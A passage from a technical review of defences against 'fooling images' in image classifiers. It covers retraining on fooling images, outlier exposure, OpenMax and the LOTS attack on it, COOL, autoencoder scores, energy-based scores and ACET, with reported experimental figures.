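The Wide ResNet figures come from Liu and colleagues, who compared DUQ with their own method. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) again found that SNGP generalises as well as an ordinary network. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) still counts SNGP among the strongest single-model methods, but says it preserves distances only approximately. *probly* (2026) describes a related method, Deep Deterministic Uncertainty, which keeps the softmax and fits a Gaussian to each class's features after training. It too depends on spectral normalisation to keep outliers from collapsing onto the data.

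SNGP detects ordinary outliers well. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN images as the outliers, it raised the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect, from 0.781 to 0.990. With CIFAR-100, which is more similar to CIFAR-10, the area rose from 0.835 to 0.905. But these outliers, like those in the DUQ experiments, came from existing datasets, so the results support only claims about fixed sets of images. An attacker who knows the design can start from noise and follow the gradient to bring the image's features closer to a class's centroid or to the features of a training photograph. Neither DUQ's penalty nor SNGP's bound rules out this search succeeding while the image still looks like noise.

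## Training on fooling images as an extra class

The obvious response to fooling images is to label them as an extra class and train the network to recognise them. This changes the training data but not the network's units. Nguyen and colleagues tried it in the paper that introduced the images.

### The retraining loop

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune began with an ordinary network trained on n classes and evolved CPPN images that it classified with high confidence. They added these images to the training set as class n + 1, trained a second network on the enlarged set and evolved new images to fool it. These images also went into class n + 1, and the researchers could then repeat the process. One extra class is enough for every round because it covers images that fool any of the networks.

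Each run of evolution added images to the extra class, half from the first generation and half from the last, so the class contained both CPPN patterns that evolution had not yet improved and finished fooling images.

### Fifteen networks on MNIST

The second MNIST network trained on 6,000 fooling images, about as many as there are examples of each digit. Each later network got 1,000 more. The table shows some of the fifteen networks.

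| Network | Fooling images in training set | Error on original digits | Median confidence of new fooling images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.94% | 99.99% |
| 2 | 6,000 | 0.87% | 97.42% |
| 4 | 8,000 | 0.83% | 72.52% |
| 5 | 9,000 | 0.96% | 97.55% |
| 7 | 11,000 | 0.98% | 76.13% |
| 8 | 12,000 | 1.01% | 99.96% |
| 15 | 19,000 | 0.95% | 99.15% |

Retraining did not hurt clean accuracy. The best and worst of the fifteen networks differ by 18 digits out of 10,000, with no trend. But retraining didn't stop the attack, even though fooling images made up about a quarter of the last training set. The drops in confidence at networks 4 and 7 were probably luck in particular training runs, because the networks that came next, trained on the same images plus 1,000 more, again gave new fooling images over 97% confidence.

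The networks learned to recognize the old fooling images almost perfectly. Nguyen and colleagues also measured error on a validation set that included fooling images from earlier rounds, and the two error rates together imply that network 15 misclassified only about 2 of those 2,300 images. But the same algorithm that made those images still found new ones that fooled the network.

### One round on ImageNet

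Retraining worked much better on ImageNet. Nguyen and colleagues added 9,000 fooling images as a 1,001st class, about seven times the size of an ordinary class, and retrained AlexNet once. The median confidence of newly evolved CPPN images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%, while error on the original validation photographs stayed at 42.6%. Retraining did not prevent fooling when the extra class was no larger than the others, and on MNIST even an oversized class had not helped. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that a network can tell CPPN images from photographs more easily than from handwritten digits, which seems plausible, since digits are also simple shapes on a plain background.

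The network may have learned to recognise CPPN images in general, rather than images that contain no familiar object, so those figures alone don't show that a designer can prevent fooling without losing accuracy. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues showed the network 70 recognisable CPPN pictures from PicBreeder, and it put 45 of them in the fooling class. They counted these answers as correct, since CPPNs had made the pictures, and concluded that the network had learned features common to all CPPN images.

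For a designer who wants to reject only unrecognisable images, many of those 45 answers are mistakes. Some may be defensible, because a picture can be recognisable and still show something outside the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The 42.6% error rate does not include any of these answers, because the validation set contains only photographs.

If the network rejects one style of image, an attacker can use another. The paper reports no gradient ascent or raw-pixel evolution against the retrained network, and those attacks produce images that look nothing like CPPN patterns. The low median of 11.7% may also partly reflect the budget of 5,000 generations, since longer CPPN searches did better in the 2025 rerun. ImageNet also had only one round of retraining, and on MNIST a drop in one round twice disappeared in the next. The experiment supports a claim about what CPPN evolution can find at that budget,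 but it is little evidence about other searches.

### Training on random noise

Goodfellow and colleagues, who used the older term "rubbish class examples" for fooling images, ran a simpler version of the experiment. The traditional way to handle such inputs is to give the network an extra output with a constant score, so that it rejects an input unless some real class scores higher. In a nearly linear network, however, inputs far from the data often score high enough to be accepted.

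Training worked better on unmodified Gaussian noise. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network that never gave any class a probability above 50% on such noise, with no loss of accuracy on clean images. But changing the noise by a single gradient step could still fool the network. They did not report how often this worked, so we can't tell whether the training made the attack harder.

A rough calculation shows why random noise makes poor training data. In a weighted sum over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, where every weight has size m, noise with a standard deviation of 1 typically changes the sum by about m√3072, or 55m, because the positive and negative terms partly cancel. An attacker who changes each value by only 0.1, with the same sign as its weight, changes the sum by 307m, more than five times as much. Random samples almost never align with the weights this well, so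 training on them doesn't expose the network to the directions an attacker would choose.

### Outlier exposure

Instead of noise or evolved patterns, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, trained networks on large collections of natural images from outside the known classes. Their method, outlier exposure, adds no class. It asks the network to give each of its K known classes the same probability on every outlier, by minimising

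average over known images of [ −log p_y(x) ] + λ · average over outliers of [ −(1/K) · (log p₁(x′) + … + log p_K(x′)) ]

The first term is the usual training loss, where y is the correct class of a known image x. The second is smallest when the network gives every class a probability of 1/K for the outlier x′. With ten classes, this minimum is log 10, or about 2.3. The term rises to about 8.2 if the network gives one class 99.9% and divides the rest equally. The constant λ sets the weight of the second term. Hendrycks and colleagues used 0.5 for images, which they chose so that classification accuracy would barely change.

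The outliers for networks trained on SVHN or CIFAR came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a web-scraped collection, with the CIFAR images removed. The outliers for Tiny ImageNet (200 ImageNet classes at low resolution) and Places365 (photographs of scenes) came from ImageNet classes outside the standard 1,000. Most of the networks were already trained and needed only ten more passes through the known data. Hendrycks and colleagues then tested them on different outliers, such as noise, textures, emojis and photographs from other datasets. Their false-alarm rate is the share of real images that a detector wrongly flags when its threshold catches 95% of outliers.

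| Known data | False alarms, ordinary | False alarms, exposed | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 6.3% | 0.1% | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.9% | 9.5% | 89.3% | 97.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.7% | 38.5% | 73.1% | 87.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 66.3% | 14.0% | 64.9% | 92.2% |
| Places365 | 63.5% | 28.2% | 66.5% | 90.6% |

These are large gains, and on CIFAR-10 they came with almost no loss of accuracy. Adding outlier exposure after ordinary training raised error from 5.16% to 5.27%. With outliers included from the start of training, error fell to 4.26% and false alarms fell further, to 6.15%.

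Some results were weaker than the averages suggest. Outliers that resemble the known classes remained hard to detect. With CIFAR-10 images as outliers for a CIFAR-100 network, AUROC rose only from 75.4% to 75.7%. Noise, which is closer to a fooling image, also remained a problem for some networks. To catch 95% of Gaussian noise images, the exposed Tiny ImageNet network had to flag 45.4% of real photographs. Scoring each image by its whole set of probabilities, instead of by confidence alone, raised AUROC on this noise from 76.5% to 97.1%. The network had therefore learned much of the difference between noise and photographs, but confidence alone was a poor measure of it.

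The results depend on which outliers are used in training. When Hendrycks and colleagues made outliers by adding noise to the known images, the network memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting new kinds of outliers. A CIFAR-10 network did better with outliers from 30 CIFAR-100 classes than from 10, but adding more classes made little difference. Giving extra weight to the hardest outliers improved detection of hard outliers but made detection of noise slightly worse.

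Hendrycks and colleagues took every test outlier from a dataset or a simple generator. They did not attack the exposed network by searching for images it would accept, nor did they search for the worst outlier during training, as some later defences do. Their results are strong evidence that exposure helps a network reject many kinds of outlier from fixed sets, but no evidence that it helps against images found by searching for ones the network accepts.

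### An extra class or a uniform target

The two methods ask for different answers but learn much the same thing. Consider a point x in image space, and let q be the share of the training data there that comes from the known classes, with outliers counted at their weight in the loss. Let r_k be the probability that a known image at x belongs to class k. A network that minimised its loss perfectly would give class k the probability

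- q · r_k with an extra class, which would itself get 1 − q
- q · r_k + (1 − q)/K with a uniform target

Suppose there are ten classes, r_k is 1 for one of them, and q is 0.1. The extra-class network gives that class a probability of 10%, and the uniform-target network gives it 19%. As q falls to zero, these probabilities fall to 0% and 10%. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) found that both methods score images by combining the same two quantities, and that a simple detector of q alone also works well if it is trained jointly with the classifier.

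Neither formula helps in regions with no training data. The network has no value of q to learn there, so its output depends on how it extrapolates from the data it has. Most fooling images lie in such regions, which explains how a network can classify thousands of old fooling images correctly and still be wrong about new ones.

Using an extra class still differs in practice from training toward a uniform target. With a uniform target, a cat-or-dog classifier should answer 50–50 both for an aeroplane and for an animal that might be either, so its output may not distinguish outliers from ambiguous photographs. An extra class separates the two. The theorem on ReLU networks also guarantees high confidence in some class far from the data. That class can be the extra one, which would be the right answer, but nothing ensures that it will be.

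Even so, Hendrycks and colleagues found an extra class less competitive than the uniform target, but gave no figures. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, call an extra class the most natural remedy, but show how narrowly it can generalise. They trained a network to tell keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. It rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but often failed to reject hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. They conclude that an extra class works only when the training outliers are very similar to those the network will encounter. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), which compares the two methods on images of plant disease, treats the extra class as a rough upper bound on what can be achieved when the developer knows the outliers in advance. A defender against fooling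 images does not know them in advance, because the attacker makes them after the network is trained.

### Recent versions and their costs

Newer work suggests that outlier exposure can reduce accuracy. When Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with natural images as outliers, its clean accuracy fell significantly. Its accuracy fell by more than 10% on shifted inputs, which show the known classes in an altered form. The network had learned to give low-confidence predictions for a wide range of unfamiliar images, including some that showed known classes. The fall in clean accuracy conflicts with the small change that Hendrycks and colleagues measured, perhaps because the networks and outliers were different. The fall on shifted inputs does not conflict with their accuracy figures, which came from unshifted test images.

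*AOE* (2026) argues that the uniform target shrinks the margins between classes too much. It replaces the target with a softened version of the network's own prediction, so that an outlier resembling a truck can keep a slightly higher probability for "truck". The method learns the amount of softening during training. It improves detection and keeps accuracy competitive, but when outliers are far from all the known classes, the softened labels become nearly uniform and most of the advantage disappears. It should therefore improve little on the original method for images of static.

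Much of the other recent work tries to produce outliers close to the known classes, where outlier exposure was weak. *Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes one technique, which blends known images with outliers pixel by pixel. *BootOOD* (2025) uses no real outliers and builds artificial ones from the features of known images, partly because making the main classifier cope with a wide variety of outliers can reduce its accuracy. This also avoids the problem, raised in *AP-OOD* (2026), that large, varied collections of outliers don't exist for every task. Recordings of faulty machines, for instance, are scarce because faults are rare. But fooling images are usually far from the known classes, and the experiment with difficult outliers suggests that concentrating on nearby outliers can make a network slightly worse at rejecting noise.

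Real outliers carry a different risk. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) warns that a detector can overfit to incidental differences between the datasets used for known images and outliers. It then learns to tell the datasets apart without learning which images belong to no known class, much as the retrained AlexNet learned to recognize CPPN-generated images.

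## Scores that let a classifier reject an input

Outlier exposure and retraining on fooling images both need examples of what the network should reject, and neither reliably handles images unlike those examples. Other defences use only the known classes. They score how typical an input is of those classes and reject it if the score is poor.

The simplest score for rejecting inputs is the classifier's confidence, but fooling images often score above the rejection threshold. Mahdavi and Carvalho (2021), in *A Survey on Open Set Recognition*, point out that low confidence identifies inputs that lie between known classes rather than inputs outside all of them.

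### OpenMax

Bendale and his co-author Terrance Boult looked at all the logits instead of only the highest. A photograph of a hammerhead shark also raises the logits for other sharks, whales and large fish, but not for birds or baseballs. An attack that maximises one class does nothing to preserve this pattern. Many fooling images have very low logits for the other classes, probably because lowering those also raises the top class's softmax probability.

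OpenMax replaces softmax in a network that is already trained. The preparation has two steps:

1. For each class j, average the logits of all the training images that the network classifies correctly. This gives the class's mean activation vector.
2. Measure how far each of those images lies from the mean, and fit a Weibull distribution to the 20 largest distances.

The Weibull is one of three families that extreme value theory allows for the largest values in a big sample, under mild conditions. The fitted curve turns a distance d into a probability that the input is too far from the mean to belong to the class:

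F_j(d) = 1 − exp( −((d − τ_j)/λ_j)^κ_j )

Here τ_j, λ_j and κ_j are the fitted shift, scale and shape. When a new image arrives, OpenMax revises its ten largest logits. It multiplies the logit ranked i-th by the weight

w_i = 1 − ((10 − i)/10) · F_i(d_i)

and adds whatever this removes to the logit of a new class, "unknown". It then applies softmax to all 1,001 logits. It rejects the image if "unknown" wins or if the winner's probability is below a threshold. (The published algorithm has the exponential alone where F_i stands here. That would penalise typical images, so this version follows the paper's description in words.)

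If the top logit is 15 and the other 999 are 0, softmax gives 99.97% confidence. When the image is so far from the class mean that F = 1, OpenMax reduces the top logit to 1.5 and gives "unknown" a logit of 13.5. "Unknown" then has a probability of 99.9%, so OpenMax rejects the image. When F = 0.5, the two logits are 8.25 and 6.75. The class then has a probability of 67% and "unknown" has 15%, so rejection depends on the threshold.

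Bendale tested OpenMax on AlexNet with 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs, 15,000 photographs from unused categories and 15,000 fooling images made by Nguyen and colleagues. OpenMax got 9,847 more images right than the plain network (12.3% of the total) and 3,450 more than softmax with its best threshold (4.3%). The plain network cannot reject anything, so it gets all 30,000 outliers wrong. If a rejected outlier counts as right, a net gain of only 9,847 means that OpenMax either accepted many outliers or rejected many validation photographs.

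According to Bendale, OpenMax rejects fooling images very well and has only a modest effect on correct classifications. Fitting the Weibull distribution to more than 20 distances caught more outliers and fooling images but also rejected more real photographs.

These results support a fixed-set claim, since the fooling images came from attacks on ordinary softmax networks. Bendale did not use those images to choose the threshold, which makes the test fairer, but also did not search for images that OpenMax would accept. Bendale argued that such images would be hard to find, because they would also need the right relative scores for the other 999 classes, and hoped that any image with those scores would look like its class to a person. Bendale also proved that OpenMax limits what it accepts far from the class means, but the distance in the proof is between logits, so OpenMax could still accept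 static whose logits happen to lie near a mean.

### Copying the class means

Boult later helped to test that hope. Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2017), in *Adversarial Robustness*, built an attack called LOTS (logits optimized targeting system), which steers an image's logits f(x) towards any chosen target t. It follows the gradient of

½ ‖t − f(x)‖²

with respect to the pixels and stops when the network assigns the image to the desired class, or after 500 steps. Rozsa and colleagues compared two kinds of target. An ordinary target is 100 for the desired class and −100 for all the others. The alternative is the class's mean activation vector, the same one that OpenMax stores.

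They attacked GoogLeNet, with softmax and with OpenMax, from twelve starting images. Eight were photographs. The other four were unrecognisable, two of them CPPN images and two uniform noise, and OpenMax initially labelled all four "unknown". From each, LOTS tried to reach every available class:

| Starting image | Softmax, ordinary target | Softmax, class mean | OpenMax, ordinary target | OpenMax, class mean |
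|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPPN image 1 | 99.9% | 97.9% | 81.8% | 98.2% |
| CPPN image 2 | 99.6% | 95.0% | 72.9% | 94.7% |
| Noise 1 | 99.9% | 96.1% | 79.3% | 95.6% |
| Noise 2 | 99.0% | 95.0% | 75.3% | 95.1% |

OpenMax gave some protection against ordinary targets, although 73–82% of the attacks still succeeded. When the attacks used class means as targets, 95–98% succeeded, and a test over all twelve images found no significant difference between OpenMax and softmax (p = 0.741).

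The altered images also stayed unrecognisable. Their average similarity to the starting images was between 0.95 and 0.999, on a scale of perceived similarity where 1 means identical. So an image can satisfy OpenMax's constraints and still look like static. This is not very surprising, since OpenMax checks 1,000 logits and the attacker can adjust the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour image.

The experiment used only one network and four unrecognisable images, although each image was the starting point for about 1,000 attacks. It also left out OpenMax's confidence threshold. LOTS stopped as soon as the desired class came first, however low its probability. One attack got a stingray photograph classified as "goldfish" with only 28.9% confidence. The success rates therefore show that an attacker can get past the "unknown" class, but not that the resulting images are classified with the high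 confidence expected of fooling images. More steps would probably raise the confidence, because OpenMax leaves the logits almost unchanged when they match the class mean. Rozsa and colleagues conjecture that the average logits of a few correctly classified photographs would work as a target, in which case the attacker would not need OpenMax's stored means.

### Several outputs that have to agree

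Kardan and Stanley (2016), in *Fitted Learning*, changed the output layer before training instead of adding a check afterwards. Their competitive overcomplete output layer (COOL) gives each class ω outputs and applies one softmax to the outputs of all classes together. For an image of class c, training pushes each of that class's outputs towards 1/ω and all the others towards 0. At test time, the network multiplies the outputs of each class and rescales the product:

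s_c = ω^ω · p_c1 · p_c2 · … · p_cω

With ω = 3, the score is the product of the three outputs multiplied by 27. Outputs of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 have a product of 0.018, which gives a score of 0.486, while three outputs of 1/3 give a score of 1. Adding the outputs instead would give 1, or full confidence, in both cases.

Training makes the outputs of a class agree near the training images. Elsewhere nothing makes them agree. They start from different random weights, and in a softmax one output can rise only if others fall. The theorem on ReLU networks suggests another reason COOL should help. Far along a ray, the output whose probability approaches 1 is only one of its class's ω outputs, so the class's other outputs go to 0, and so does the product of all ω.

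A larger ω makes the score stricter. With ω = 10, as in the fooling experiments, the score is 0.82 if five outputs are 20% above their target and five are 20% below. To score 0.99, any image, real or fooling, must have outputs that differ from the target by no more than about 4.5% in that pattern.

### The fooling-generator benchmark

Kardan and Stanley also introduced a way to measure fooling. A small network, the fooling generator, turns a random image z into the image that the classifier sees. With z and the classifier fixed, gradient descent adjusts the generator's weights to raise the classifier's output for a chosen digit. Sigmoid units keep every pixel between 0 and 1. Each digit gets 20 trials of up to 10,000 updates, and a trial succeeds if the classifier's confidence exceeds 99%.

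The generator was a single fully connected layer. Because its input z never changes and every pixel has its own weights, plain gradient descent on the weights has the same effect as gradient descent on the pixels before the sigmoid, with a step about 260 times the learning rate, or about 0.0026 at the learning rate of 0.00001. The benchmark is therefore essentially slow gradient ascent from one kind of starting point. A convolutional generator would favour more regular images, and an evolutionary search would not need gradients, so either might find images that this attack misses. Kardan and Stanley tried generators with several layers but kept the single layer because it was fastest.

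On MNIST, the attack fooled an ordinary convolutional network in all 200 trials and a COOL network in 47% of them. It never fooled COOL for the digit 1. Clean accuracy was 99.14% for the ordinary network and 99.18% for COOL. On CIFAR-100, COOL raised clean accuracy from 72.79% to 74.72%, but Kardan and Stanley report no fooling test on colour photographs.

The attack used the errors of the separate outputs instead of the final product, so it may look as if it missed part of the defence. In fact, if the attacker uses the same targets as training, the loss is

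−(1/ω) · log(p_c1 · p_c2 · … · p_cω)

and lowering it raises the product. The budget is a bigger concern. Fooling COOL took more than 5,000 updates on average, compared with fewer than 13 for the ordinary network. With a limit of 10,000, some of the failed trials might well have succeeded if they had continued.

### Checking whether an autoencoder can reproduce the image

The scores so far use only a classifier's outputs. *Denoising Autoencoders for Overgeneralization in Neural Networks* (Spigler, 2017) added a check that also uses the image's pixels. A denoising autoencoder is a network that learns to restore clean images from noisy copies. If r(x) is its reconstruction of an image x, and the added noise is small, the difference r(x) − x is approximately proportional to the gradient of the log-density of the training data. The autoencoder therefore moves an image towards places where training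 images are more common. At a peak of the density the gradient is zero, so the image comes back almost unchanged. The difference thus gives some information about the density without requiring a full generative model.

Spigler's score for an image with D pixels is

c(x) = exp( −(α/D) · ‖r(x) − x‖ ) · Γ(x)

The first factor falls as the reconstruction gets worse. The second is needed because the gradient is also zero at the low points of the density. It uses the average

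γ(x) = (1/D) · Σ_i ( ∂r_i/∂x_i − 1 )

with Γ = 1 if γ ≤ 0 and Γ = exp(−βγ) otherwise. Near a peak, the autoencoder undoes small changes to a pixel, so the derivatives are below 1 and Γ stays at 1. Near a low point it exaggerates them, and Γ falls. The classifier's probabilities are then multiplied by c(x), so they no longer have to sum to 1.

The constant α has to suit the threshold. Spigler set it to 3 for a 99% threshold on MNIST and to 20 for a 90% threshold. Two 28 × 28 images with valid pixel values are at most 28 apart, so with α = 3 the first factor stays above 0.89 even for the worst possible reconstruction. An image passes the 99% threshold only if its reconstruction is within about 2.6 of the original. The score is therefore not a probability, as Spigler acknowledges.

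### How the two designs compare

Spigler ran the fooling-generator benchmark on an ordinary convolutional network, the same network with COOL, and the same network with an autoencoder. He used MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. He also reported thresholded accuracy, which the original benchmark had left out.

| Data | Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy above 90% | Accuracy above 99% | Fooled at 90% | Fooled at 99% |
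|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.35% | 99.23% | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| MNIST | COOL | 99.33% | 98.1% | 93.54% | 34.5% | 4.5% |
| MNIST | Autoencoder, shared weights | 98.98% | 98.11% | 96.8% | 0% | 0% |
| MNIST | Autoencoder, separate weights | 99.14% | 98.41% | – | 0% | – |
| Fashion-MNIST | Ordinary | 91.65% | 90.91% | 89.27% | 100% | 30.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | COOL | 91.23% | 87% | 65.3% | 0% | 0% |
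| Fashion-MNIST | Autoencoder, shared weights | 91.59% | 77.8% | 64.87% | 0% | 0% |

On MNIST, the autoencoder stopped every attack and lost about two points of thresholded accuracy at the 99% threshold. On Fashion-MNIST, both designs also stopped every attack, but they lost about 24 points at that threshold. Clean accuracy, by contrast, fell by less than half a point. At the 90% threshold, COOL did clearly better on Fashion-MNIST, with 87% thresholded accuracy against 77.8% for the other design.

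Simply raising the ordinary network's threshold might have worked as well on Fashion-MNIST. Going from 90% to 99% cut fooling from 100% to 30.5% and lowered thresholded accuracy by only 1.6 points. The table doesn't include higher thresholds, but one might have stopped the attack with a loss of much less than 24 points, so the comparison doesn't establish that either design is worth its loss of accuracy there.

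The autoencoder's zeros also come from an attack that did not use its score. The generator was trained on the classifier's probabilities, before c(x) scaled them down. Spigler ran a second attack on MNIST that used the final scores, at the 99% threshold. It fooled the autoencoder in 1% of trials, after an average of 5,471 updates, and never fooled COOL. These results do not support his conclusion that the autoencoder significantly outperforms the other models under direct attack.

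COOL did better here than in the main test, where 4.5% of attacks succeeded. This is odd, because an attack on the final score should be at least as strong. The search probably stalled. A product of ten small outputs is almost exactly zero over much of the image space, so the attacker has hardly any gradient to follow unless they work carefully with its logarithm. The autoencoder score may create a similar difficulty, so the 1% is not a safe upper limit either.

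Other changes to the set-up had large effects on COOL. When Spigler's networks used sigmoid units, as in the original study, the attack fooled COOL in 95.5% of trials at 99%, slightly more than the 91% for an ordinary network. With ReLUs and a generator that learned 100 times faster, it fooled COOL in 56.5% of trials at 90%, up from 34.5%. The attack never fooled the autoencoder in either test. The theorem may explain part of the difference between the units, since it applies to ReLUs and not to sigmoids, although these images stay within the pixel range. COOL is hard to rely on because its failure rate varies between 0% and 95.5% with such choices.

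One result for the autoencoder is more encouraging. When Spigler trained it with a heavy penalty on large weights, the direct attack succeeded every time, after about 6,500 updates on average, but the images it produced closely resembled real digits, so they were not fooling images. Thresholded accuracy at 99% fell to 87.84%, a large loss for MNIST. As with dense associative memory, the evidence covers only small images of digits and one kind of gradient search.

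### Energy and later scores

Most recent work on rejection starts from a finished classifier and leaves its weights alone. A common choice is the energy score of Liu and colleagues (2020), which Gursoy and Mansard (2026), in *TriScore*, give as

E(x) = −T · log( exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(z_K/T) )

where the z's are the logits and T is a temperature. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* describes how to read it: lower energy means that an input is more like the training data. Unlike softmax, the energy score depends on the overall level of the logits. With ten classes and T = 1, one logit of 12 and nine of 2 give the same confidence as one logit of 2 and nine of −8, namely 99.96%. The energies are about −12 and −2, so the score can separate two inputs that softmax cannot.

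The energy score should help against fooling images that get high confidence by lowering all the other logits, as many of those in the OpenMax study seemed to. But an attacker can raise the winning logit instead. The energy is never higher than minus the largest logit, so one large logit is enough to make an image look typical. The score also offers no protection far from the data, because the energy falls without limit wherever the largest logit of a ReLU network keeps growing along a ray.

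Newer scores combine the logits in other ways. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) introduces LogitGap, the average difference between the largest logit and the others, usually restricted to the highest-ranking classes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) adds other high logits to the largest one and chooses which to add for each network.

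LogitGap's improvements on ordinary outliers are modest. For a CIFAR-10 network tested on six other datasets, with each score set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images, LogitGap accepted 34.9% of outliers, compared with 37.2% for plain confidence and 48.3% for the energy score. The main experiments used existing image datasets as outliers and included no attacker. A LOTS attack with ordinary targets would be a hard test for LogitGap, because the attack tries to create a gap of 200 between the desired class and every other class.

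Scores computed only from logits, such as energy, LogitGap and OpenMax, also cannot distinguish between two images with the same logits. If an attacker gives static the logits of a real photograph, the static gets the photograph's score too. We don't yet know how exactly static can match a photograph's logits, but LOTS suggests that it can come close enough to matter.

TriScore combines an energy score, which is computed from the logits, with two other signals: how easily a small change in the network's late features would change the prediction, and how much the probabilities change when the image is flipped or cropped. Gursoy and Mansard compared it with 15 existing scores on four ImageNet networks, using photographs altered by ten kinds of attack. TriScore had the best average AUROC on all four networks. Several of the existing scores were close to random guessing on at least one network,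 and that network varied by score.

That is a harder test than ordinary outliers, but as Gursoy and Mansard acknowledge, the attacks were designed to change the classifier's answer without accounting for the detectors. They also started from recognisable photographs. The results are therefore weak evidence of how TriScore would perform against someone searching for static that it accepts.

Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues (2023) attacked two scores directly in *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks*. They followed the gradients of the largest softmax probability and the largest logit to make unknown classes look familiar and known ones look new. *HALO* (2025) describes a similar attack on scores that depend on how uneven the softmax probabilities are. That attack substantially lowered the AUROC of a score based on distances between features, though it was not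 designed for that score.

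## Training for low confidence on worst-case outliers

Defenders can search for outliers that a network accepts and then train on them. Nguyen and colleagues ran such a search once per network, between rounds of training. Hein and colleagues proved that ReLU networks become overconfident far from the data, and they built a search into every training step so that it always targets the network's current weights. They called the method adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET).

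### ACET

At each step, ACET draws a noise image Z and uses PGD to look for the image u in the perturbation ball around Z to which the network gives the highest confidence. It then adjusts the weights to lower that confidence. The full objective is to minimise

average over training images of [ −log p_y(x) ] + λ · average over noise images of [ max over u within ε of Z of ( max_k log p_k(u) ) ]

The second term is smallest when every class has the same probability at the worst point in the ball. Hein and colleagues also trained networks on the noise images without searching for the worst point, and called this confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA). CEDA is essentially outlier exposure with noise instead of photographs.

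Half of the noise images were training images with their pixels shuffled. The other half had every pixel value drawn uniformly at random. A Gaussian filter blurred all of them, giving the noise some of the smooth patches that photographs have, and the contrast was then stretched back to the full range from 0 to 1. With λ = 1, half of every training batch was noise.

The radius ε was 0.3 per pixel value. In training, PGD took 40 steps of 0.0075, just enough to reach the edge of the ball. In testing it took 200 steps of the same size, so it could change direction several times. The images it found, which Hein and colleagues call adversarial noise, looked nothing like the training images.

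| Trained on | Method | Test error | Confidence, test images | Confidence, noise | Confidence, adversarial noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 0.51% | 99.1% | 46.3% | 100% |
| MNIST | CEDA | 0.74% | 98.7% | 10.0% | 10.2% |
| MNIST | ACET | 0.66% | 98.6% | 10.0% | 16.2% |
| SVHN | Ordinary | 3.53% | 98.0% | 72.0% | 100% |
| SVHN | CEDA | 3.50% | 97.7% | 10.0% | 94.6% |
| SVHN | ACET | 3.52% | 97.8% | 10.0% | 10.1% |
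| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 8.87% | 94.9% | 82.5% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | CEDA | 8.87% | 94.6% | 10.0% | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ACET | 8.44% | 94.8% | 10.0% | 11.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 31.97% | 75.1% | 61.4% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | CEDA | 32.74% | 73.4% | 1.0% | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | ACET | 32.24% | 72.8% | 1.0% | 1.3% |

The confidence figures are averages, and the lowest possible value is 1% on CIFAR-100 and 10% on the other datasets. On the three colour datasets, CEDA taught the network to give noise the lowest possible confidence, but searching near the noise raised confidence back above 94%. Goodfellow and colleagues had encountered the same problem with Gaussian noise. ACET almost eliminated the problem with very little loss of performance on real images. Test error rose by 0.15 points on MNIST and 0.27 on CIFAR-100, and fell on the other two datasets. Confidence on real test images fell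 by at most 2.3 points, so a confidence threshold should reject few additional photographs.

This is among the best results for any defence against fooling images, because the search targeted the defended network and the test covered colour photographs. But a few attacks can succeed without changing the average much. If the threshold accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 photographs, 0.8% of the adversarial noise images also pass. The equivalent figure for MNIST is 4.2%. An attacker can start again from new noise, and at those rates would need about 125 attempts on CIFAR-10 and 24 on MNIST. The images that pass may not reach the 99% confidence of the 2014 attacks, since the threshold could be well below that.

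The test also used PGD, which may stall where ACET has made the probabilities nearly equal. A search that uses only output scores would be a useful check here, as it would for dense associative memory.

### Where ACET fails

Hein and colleagues also measured confidence on unrelated image sets. A network trained on house numbers with ACET had an average confidence of 14.8% on photographs of classrooms, compared with 72.2% for the ordinary network. For a CIFAR-10 network shown house numbers, ACET reduced confidence from 80.0% to 26.3%. But the CIFAR-10 network's confidence stayed at 76.4% on CIFAR-100 images and rose slightly on classrooms, from 73.8% to 74.5%. An MNIST network was still 75.2% confident on handwritten letters, down from 82.1%, though some letters look like digits. Training on noise seems to help a network recognize images that look nothing like its training data, but not unknown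 objects in ordinary photographs.

ACET can also fail on a different kind of noise. When Hein and colleagues repeated their scaled-noise experiment on the ACET networks, those trained on MNIST and CIFAR-100 gave none of the resulting valid images more than 95% confidence. The CIFAR-10 network exceeded that level on only 3.4% of them, but the SVHN network exceeded it on 50.2%, even though its average confidence on adversarial noise was only 10.1%. The scaled images are unblurred and many of their pixel values are at the limits of the allowed range, so they look quite different from the noise used in training.

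The gap is unsurprising given the size of image space. A ball of radius 0.3 covers at most 60% of the range of each pixel value. For CIFAR-10, one ball therefore contains at most 0.6^3072 of all possible images, or less than one part in 10^681. Training can visit only a few million balls, so ACET depends on the network generalising everywhere else.

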